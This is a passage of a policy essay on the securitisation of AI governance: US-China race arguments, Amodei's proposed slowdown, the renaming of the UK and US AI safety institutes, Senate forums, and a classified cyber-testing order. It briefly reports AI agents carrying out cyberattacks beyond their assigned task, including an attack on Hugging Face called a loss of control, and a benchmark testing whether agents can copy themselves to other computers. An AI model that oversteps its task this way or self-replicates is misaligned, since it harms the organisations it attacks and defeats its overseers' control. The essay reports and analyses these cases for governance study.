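Abiri argues that when politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, policy choices with several legitimate answers become "binary questions of national survival", and leniency towards companies looks like the only patriotic option. He calls the resulting doctrine the Regulation Sacrifice, which holds that gaining a month of speed does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight. Securitisation theorists usually worry about states seizing extraordinary powers, but here the extraordinary step is for a state to give up powers it would normally use.

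Abiri's claim goes too far if it is applied to security language in general. Gladstone used the language of weapons to call for a licensing agency. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2024 framework for reducing extreme AI risks in which four senators, including Mitt Romney, cited foreign adversaries and terrorists. The claim fits better when the danger is falling behind, because a rule for AI companies then looks like a handicap. Even so, the race framing didn't save the ban on state laws, and Abiri himself describes Democrats who wanted to beat China and thought well-designed rules would help.

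He is more persuasive when he accepts that there is a race and asks whether dropping the rules would win it. Dropping them would help only if the rules slow development enough to matter, a temporary speedup produces a lasting lead, and being first improves security more than carelessness reduces it.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a lasting American lead. The index used scores from the Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI and nearly twelve times as much private investment. More recently, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China six or seven months behind, so the American lead has survived but is still short. A lead that short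 seems too small a gain to justify giving up safeguards, but it might be decisive if Aschenbrenner is right that AI could soon do a decade of research in a year.

Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. IBM reported that new data standards cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58%, but this was IBM's own programme, not a government inspection. The median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms gave the regulator more resources and fixed timetables, so reviews became faster but still took months. Abiri also reports that Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for a compulsory security assessment in China. An American company that waited that long while its Chinese rivals kept moving could lose nearly the whole lead. Most leading Chinese models later passed in weeks, he adds, so the length of the delay depends heavily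 on how well the regulator is run.

The last condition is the hardest to check. Abiri expects deregulation to leave the country more exposed first to cyberattacks, then to biological weapons and eventually to systems that nobody controls. Vice President JD Vance, among others, fears what authoritarian states will do with AI if the United States is not ahead. These are mostly forecasts, and nobody can yet compare the two dangers with much confidence.

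### Is China in the same race?

Sceptics think Americans are wrong to see China as racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for AI, is about using AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a large state project to build AGI would require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think it will need a body.

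China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required security assessments and algorithm registration for generative AI. Some of this is censorship, since models must respect "core socialist values". Regulators also dropped a general licensing requirement from the final rules. Some Chinese experts share the fears of their American colleagues. Wasil and Durgin quote computer scientists at Peking University, who wrote in a paper that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. But Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they can't tell how common such views are.

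People who believe in the race have a good answer to much of this, which is that China can be a serious competitor without being obsessed with AGI. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's modest spending may also reflect limited access to chips and capital rather than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer chips and less capital, it would make little sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on scale. With more chips, they might. And a country that stays half a year behind can quickly copy whatever the Americans show to be possible, even if it hadn't planned to build it.

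The public evidence therefore fits a contest over technology, markets and military power better than a race by the Chinese state to reach AGI first. The claim that a few months' delay from safety rules would be fatal depends on there being a point at which one side wins for good, and on China racing to reach it. Ordinary competition, in which countries overtake one another and catch up again, leaves much more room for caution.

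### Amodei asks for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) asked his own industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that AI agents from OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then getting companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and finally seeking coordination with other governments, including China's. But he insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime, and he again backed controls on chips.

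ChinaTalk examined whether that condition could be met. It estimated that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely, for instance through distillation (training on another model's outputs). Suppose learning from American models saves China six months, and American companies hold back each new model for six extra months of safety tests. Chinese companies would then wait six more months for new American models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. The delay wouldn't stop a rival that stole the models before release.

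Limits on computing power would slow the Americans more. At the tenfold yearly gain that Aschenbrenner estimated, a company that gave up half its computing power would lose log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a year's progress. That is between three and four months, more than half the current lead. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the company would keep finding better algorithms at the same rate, even though it needs chips to test them. ChinaTalk likewise expected such limits to use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

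Altman agreed with Amodei. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. Trump disagreed, replying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony. Amodei's condition about China did not satisfy the Americans it was presumably meant to reassure, and it prompted the Global Times' complaint.

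In *The Race to What?*, the blogger Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asked what it means to lead, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination. He also asked why we should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

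### Talks without brakes

Trump met Xi in Washington later that month. On the morning of 24 September, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The next day the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). That weekend Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

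Some Chinese scholars had suggested something close to an incident channel. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University, argued that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and that talk of a race makes each side more likely to interpret it as one. Xiao thought grand agreements were unrealistic and recommended small steps, such as exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about incidents.

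In November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trump softened a little. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he told CBS he didn't mind guardrails but wouldn't accept rules that put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. In the same interview, he wrongly said that China "has no guardrails" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

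Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. On 19 November the two leaders agreed that a person should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting.

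VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua did report that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the competition has held back an international safety framework. The autumn talks are compatible with that, since the two governments promised no limits on development, but they also show that some cooperation is possible despite the race framing.

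### Did safety advocates help their opponents?

Amodei had argued since 2023 that the United States must not hand the lead to its adversaries. When he asked for a slower pace, his opponents could cite that argument against him. They could also use it to attack the character of anyone who warned about AI. In September Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive on stage at a conference and said that people who attack AI were playing into the hands of others who don't want it to succeed, and that "could also be China". A critic who accepts that the United States is in a race for survival has a harder time explaining why it is unfair to suspect AI's critics of helping China.

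Talk of a race may also hurt advocates of safety rules in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when Washington published the AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were pressing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, and the race talk in it came from the Trump administration.

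Zuckerberg was using China as an argument against regulation in 2018, five years before Amodei's testimony, so safety advocates did not give companies that argument. The companies that oppose safety laws also had plenty of money and motive to keep making it. Advocates may have made it more respectable, because a warning about China sounds less self-serving from someone who also wants rules for his own company. In return, they got export controls, a policy many of them wanted.

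Transformer and Abiri document who used the argument, but not who was persuaded by it or why. A researcher could start by counting how often opponents of bills such as SB 1047 quoted safety advocates on China in testimony and campaign material. If opponents mostly cited DeepSeek or Chinese government plans, the advocates probably made little difference. If they kept quoting Amodei, the charge against the advocates would look stronger.

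An experiment could give better evidence of cause and effect. Legislative staff would read a warning about AI from one named speaker, either in a version that says China must not get ahead or in one that doesn't mention China. Everyone would then read the same industry argument that a safety law would help China. If that argument reduced support for the law more among those who had read the first version, the race framing would have caused the difference. The staff could also rate the speaker's credibility, since mentioning China might make them trust the speaker more even if it weakened their support for the law.

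## How government AI safety institutes became security bodies

Governments have also applied security language to the offices that test AI models for them. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and by June 2025 both had dropped "safety" from the name. The British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became CAISI, which the Trump administration renamed again in the autumn of 2026. British ministers said the work would stay the same, while critics of the American change saw a retreat from work on harms such as discrimination. Comparing each institute's assigned role with what it did helps to judge who is right.

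### What Britain dropped and added

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would test the most advanced models in four areas: the help a model could give attackers, its effects on society, the strength of its safeguards, and abilities that might lead to loss of control. They could not block a model's release and would not certify any model as safe. The institute's work already included tests related to national security, which ministers argued only governments could run because the testers need very sensitive knowledge.

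The AI Safety Institute's work on society covered psychological harm, privacy, bias, discrimination and trust in institutions. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* cited software that checks training data for bias as an example of the tools the institute would provide. By early 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was joining to lead research on societal impacts.

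Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Freedom of speech had not been one of the four areas, so the institute gave up little by ruling it out. Kyle may have been thinking of the Trump administration, whose commerce secretary would soon complain about "censorship".

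| Subject | Remit in November 2023 | Remit in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | One of four areas for testing | Main focus |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the work on society | A matter for other teams in the department |
| Psychological harm and privacy | Part of the work on society | No mention |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not among the testing priorities | New criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
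| Loss of control | One of four areas for testing | No mention on 14 February, back in on 24 February |

The institute was also to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

In the same announcement, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". This misdescribes the institute's remit, because the 2023 plan listed bias and discrimination as subjects for early tests. It could still accurately describe how staff had spent their time, since the plan shows only what the institute meant to do.

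In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and through a programme on adopting AI responsibly. As he described them, neither would test the most advanced models for bias. That had been the institute's job under the 2023 plan, so the change went beyond the name, at least on paper.

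### Loss of control after the renaming

The Munich announcement was about misuse and didn't mention loss of control. Kyle reintroduced the subject ten days later, when he warned Onwurah and Parliament that risks might also come "from the models themselves". He told Parliament that the institute would be critical to dealing with these risks.

The institute kept working on the problem in 2025. In April it published RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers without human help, an ability the 2023 plan had listed. Much of that research probably began before the renaming, so the Alignment Project is better evidence that the work continued. The institute launched the project in July, initially with £15 million, to fund outside research on keeping AI systems under human control.

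Ministers' statements from 2026 are vaguer. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to find risks early and test safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He didn't say which risks. Access is voluntary, so the companies decide what the institute can see. In September, the institute reported that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Loss-of-control research continued after the institute was renamed, but its share of the institute's work could have grown or shrunk since.

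### More money, and a new home in Whitehall

The British institute's funding has grown. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* reports that it received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, and £100 million for a national AI biosecurity laboratory, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's name explains little of the latest increase, which followed months of security incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also came two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

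The institute is unusual for a security body in that it has never belonged to the Home Office or the Ministry of Defence. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* explains that in July 2026 the prime minister moved it from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the civil service's use of AI. But its leadership has moved closer to the intelligence services. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025.

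The mission has changed too. The AI Security Institute now says its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The earlier wording, still on the AI Safety Institute's *About us* page, spoke of protecting both the UK and humanity from surprise. In the Munich announcement, Kyle spoke of protecting British citizens and those of allied countries, which is a narrower "referent object", securitisation theory's term for what is to be protected.

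Sometimes the switch from "safety" to "security" has changed less of the work. Britain and Canada agreed a "Science of AI Safety" partnership in 2024 and renewed it in October 2026 as an "AI security" partnership, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*. Canada's institute still has "safety" in its name. The two countries will exchange methods for evaluating models and may coordinate their tests, both of which a safety partnership could also do. The part most clearly about security is that they will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

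### The American institute loses "safety"

The US AI Safety Institute took on security work while Biden was still president, setting up the multi-agency TRAINS group in November 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left in February 2025, soon after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported that the new administration's plans for the institute were unclear.

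Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new body, CAISI, on 3 June 2025. He replaced "safety" in the name with "standards and innovation", whereas Kyle had chosen "security". In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he gave CAISI a remit that was largely about national security.

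CAISI would test models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would compare American AI with that of adversaries and look for back doors in foreign systems. It would help industry write voluntary standards, and represent the United States in opposing foreign regulations that it considered burdensome. Arguing against safety rules abroad suits a body whose purpose is to protect American industry more than it suits a safety institute.

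Lutnick's list doesn't mention bias or loss of control. It includes "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems, but only by adversaries' systems. Legislators have since treated loss of control as part of CAISI's job. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte in July 2026 described the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face as a "loss of control" that showed how urgent CAISI's mission was.

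People who follow the institute disagreed about how much it had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the same event in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

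MacKenzie's view fits the testing better. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing models and doing research as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human intentions, was still the centre's head of AI safety. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, although that total doesn't show how many dated from before the change. The announcement supports Carvao on one point, because it says officials had renegotiated earlier agreements with companies to fit Lutnick's instructions.

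The institute's budget stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal year 2024 through 2026, FedScoop reported. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer also counts a government loan, which brings CAISI's funds for 2026 to about $15 million. The British institute has between $80 million and $90 million a year by either count, and it has more than three times CAISI's staff.

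### Security officials stop the reports

The larger change in the United States came a year after Lutnick's announcement. In June 2026, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. As a civilian agency, CAISI had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers. The order was a victory for officials who wanted security to count for more in testing, but a White House national security memo from the same week left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

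The new remit didn't cause the intervention by itself, since CAISI had published assessments under it for about a year. The newspaper attributes the intervention to worry about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks. An institute with "safety" in its name would have faced the same models and the same officials. But after Lutnick defined the centre's job as finding national security threats, it became harder to tell security officials that the results didn't concern them.

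The centre also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and was temporarily replaced by Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce office that oversees the centre, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November the centre's officials had instructions to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics feared that political appointees would tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

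By then it had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered agencies on 29 September to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Little changed besides the name. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order changes no statute and that for now the two terms mean the same thing in law.

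The lack of public reports makes the two institutes hard to compare. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported what it found only to the government.

### Bias, and the price of survival

In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) argues that security has gradually pushed out concern for the public. She works at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. She writes that the US AI Safety Institute was supposed to work with universities and civil society, whereas CAISI is "industry's primary point of contact". People who want the government to check AI for discrimination therefore have a weaker claim on CAISI's time.

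Oduro's best evidence comes from before Trump returned to office. In November 2023, NIST held a workshop to plan the American institute and proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked for every group to consider civil society's concerns, because bias affects all kinds of AI testing. NIST didn't take up the suggestion, and the society group became one on safety and security. If she is right, the move away from work on bias began when "safety" replaced earlier terms such as "ethical" and "responsible", and restoring the institute's old name would not restore that work.

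Some of that work has survived elsewhere. When NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, it planned a task group on the bias and limitations of generative AI. The task group may not achieve much, since NIST has published no records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

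Defenders of the narrower remit usually argue that an institute without "safety" in its name is better than no institute. This is plausible in the United States. Trump revoked Biden's order but kept the institute, which MacKenzie credited to support from both parties, industry and the public. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, which would put CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. Republicans can more easily vote for protection against Chinese models and biological weapons than for work they associate with censorship. But nobody knows whether Trump would have closed the institute under its old name, and by November 2026 the surviving centre had no permanent director and no public reports.

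British ministers can't claim that the institute had to drop its tests for bias to survive. Kyle's government was not hostile to AI safety and showed no sign of wanting to close the institute. It could have kept the tests and added the criminal misuse team. Ministers may have had good reasons to leave bias to others, such as limited staff.

### Different meanings of safety and security

Kyle counted fraud and child sexual abuse as security matters, while Lutnick was more concerned with foreign adversaries and American leadership. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for such differences on a larger scale. They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025 from the European Union, the United States and China, but not the UK. These texts included the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

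Guo and Zhang measured which words tend to appear close together. A computer moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared in the same window. They then scored each pair of terms with normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together.

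In the European texts, the word closest to "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability" (0.34). The word closest to *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as part of the infrastructure of social order. The score between "security" and "safety" was also about twice as high in the European texts (0.32) as in the American ones (0.15).

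The American result is much weaker than it looks, because a single phrase in one document could have produced the scores for both "robustness" and "reliability". If the window moves one word at a time, as the study's counts suggest, a word that appears once falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" falls into exactly 15 in the American texts and shares 14 of them with "safety", so it seems to appear only once, right next to "safety". "Reliability" also seems to appear only once. The European result rests on far more text, since "health" must appear at least 65 times, although the AI Act repeats the stock phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". In the Chinese texts, "stability" seems to appear about nine times.

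The study also can't measure the effect of the renamings, because it combines three years of documents. "Privacy" and "right" are among the best-connected terms in the American texts, which fits Biden's order much better than Lutnick's statement. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts may not match what officials do, and that the meanings may change as AI develops.

Even so, the Chinese and European findings are a useful warning to anyone who negotiates about AI "safety" or "security". A British official who offers to cooperate on AI security might mean tests for cyberattacks and fraud, while a Chinese official could reasonably take *anquan* to include control over what chatbots tell the public. Guo and Zhang go further, arguing that technical adjustments can't overcome such differences because the governments are regulating different things, but counts of neighbouring words can't establish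 that. Two governments can agree to test whether a model helps people make nerve gas even if they disagree about what else counts as security.

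## Which experts, companies and groups gain or lose access

When American security officials stopped CAISI's public reports in June 2026, academics and campaigners lost access to evidence that officials with security clearances could presumably still see. This kind of exclusion can result from which offices handle a security issue and what they keep secret, even if nobody intends it.

### From an open hearing to a closed one

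Suppose a university computer scientist thinks an AI company has exaggerated how well its new model breaks into computers. If Congress sees this as a question about a product, a commerce committee can invite her to a public hearing, where she can explain what is wrong with the company's tests.

If Congress sees AI risk as a national security question, the armed services or intelligence committees may take it up instead. Their staff know retired officers, defence contractors and specialists on China, but may never have heard of the scientist, even if they have nothing against her.

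When AI risk is treated as a national security matter, the evidence for it may become classified. To show that an AI model is dangerous, an official might have to describe a weakness in a real network or a foreign hacking campaign that American spies are watching, and so might brief legislators in private. According to the Senate AI Working Group, senators received the first classified all-senators briefing solely on AI in 2023.

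A scientist can't attend a classified briefing without a security clearance, and in the United States she can't apply for one on her own. An agency or contractor has to sponsor her because her work requires it. A company with a classified contract can therefore sponsor its own staff, while a professor without such a contract usually has no sponsor. Foreign citizens are generally ineligible, which excludes many people who work in AI, as Hendrycks and his co-authors pointed out when they argued against strict vetting at AI companies.

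An expert who loses access can no longer check a claim she doubts, because she hasn't seen the test and colleagues who have seen it may not tell her about it. She could still be right about the model, but a senator who has heard a secret briefing has an easy reason to ignore her.

An issue can skip some of these steps. CAISI, for example, already had a security remit when it published its assessments.

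### Two Senate forums on one day

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the last two of nine "AI Insight Forums", private meetings where invited guests discussed AI with senators. One was about risk and "doomsday scenarios", and the other about national security. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 17 guests at the risk forum and 21 at the security forum.

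The official records from Chuck Schumer's office nearly match. *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* has the same 21 names for the security forum. For the risk forum, *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15, leaving out Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) had named Ballantyne as a participant in advance. Most likely, both women attended but submitted no written statement.

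| Main affiliation | Risk forum | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, investors and trade associations | 7 | 11 |
| Universities | 4 | 0 |
| Think tanks | 2 | 4 |
| Advocacy and non-profit research groups | 3 | 2 |
| Unions | 1 | 1 |
| Former officials and officers listed without a current organisation | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **17** | **21** |

A few guests could go in more than one row. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, counts here as a company guest because Miller lists her consulting firm first, but Schumer's office identified her by her think tank post. CSET belongs to a university but works as a think tank.

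Nobody attended both forums, and CSET was the only organisation that sent someone to each. Miller calls the security forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Business had 52% of the places at the security forum and 41% at the risk forum, a fairly modest difference, but the kind of business changed more. OpenAI and Anthropic came to the risk forum, while Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI, which sell to the military, came to the security forum. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks, were also at the security forum.

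No university researchers were at the security forum. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, were only at the risk forum, as was Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger of losing control of AI. The advocates at the security forum instead included Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, who both worked in their organisations' national security programmes. A civil society group probably has a better chance of being invited if it already employs someone who works on national security.

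The discussions differed too. At the security forum, Schumer mentioned China eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words and put his first questions to Schmidt. Guests talked about competition with China, military purchasing and faster clearances for technology workers. Many of the technology executives asked the government to make "big bets" on AI. Matthew Biggs, who leads a union of professional and technical workers, told Miller that he had pushed back and called for strict oversight of the money. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023), Schumer nonetheless counted more funding for defence AI among the points of consensus. After the risk forum, he said in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) that everyone could agree that unchecked AI posed "both immediate and long-term risks".

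Miller's list of topics puts nuclear and biological weapons under the risk forum, not the security one, so Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific studied biological threats, attended the risk forum. Guests at that day's "national security" forum mostly discussed the rival state, while guests at the "doomsday" forum discussed misuse and loss of control. A campaigner who persuades senators that AI is a security issue may therefore find that they discuss the rival state instead of those risks.

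The lists show who attended, but they don't prove that the word "security" determined who was invited, because the subject changed along with the label. Schumer's office wanted the second forum to cover how AI could strengthen the military, and anyone planning that meeting would invite military suppliers, whatever its title. The lists also leave out people who declined, and they reflect one office's choices on one day. For a better test, a researcher could compare the witnesses at commerce committee and armed services committee hearings on the same subject, such as AI and biological weapons.

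The guests at the risk forum weren't all neutral either. Schumer asked each guest for a "p(doom)", an estimate of the probability that AI would lead to catastrophe. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter.

### A classified test for AI models

Trump went further on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The agencies included the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier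 models".

Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". The developers and the government together select these outside organisations, which get early access mainly to protect critical infrastructure. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* reports that a draft from May would have allowed 90 days. Trump expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, Gladstone's main request in 2024.

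The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes having an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI as a significant choice. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a smaller role. Trump told the agencies to consult the department when they design the test, but did not name it among the bodies the NSA's director is to consult about whether a particular model is covered. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so independent scientists might see some results if officials choose to share them.

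The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), criticised both parts of the arrangement. The NSA helps to write the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake, whether the NSA delays a harmless model at the developer's expense or misses a dangerous one. Developers have less reason to volunteer because they can't see the test or confirm that officials apply it equally to their competitors.

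The federation also complains that nobody has published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Early access to the most powerful models is commercially valuable, and without clear rules it may go to firms that already know the right officials. The federation cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, set up in 2021, whose first members were mostly very large vendors such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how organisations could join.

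The federation proposes that NIST publish criteria for partners, and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they take no money from AI companies. The federation suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year. The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

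This would probably improve the tests but do little for the university scientist. The centres are independent of the AI companies but rely on the Defense Department and other agencies for funding, so they might hesitate to contradict those agencies. The published criteria would help outsiders more, since a rural hospital could at least learn what it needed to qualify.

Other critics compare the executive order with how governments regulate ordinary products. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that regulators of medicines and cars use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* accepts that some details may need to stay secret, but notes that the order has no published appeal process.

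Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* offers a workable compromise by comparing the review with export controls on chips. Export control officials use public measures such as processor speed to decide which chips to examine. The government could likewise publish a threshold for AI models, perhaps based on computing power, and keep only the tests secret. Any developer could then tell whether its model was due for review.

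### What security agencies offer

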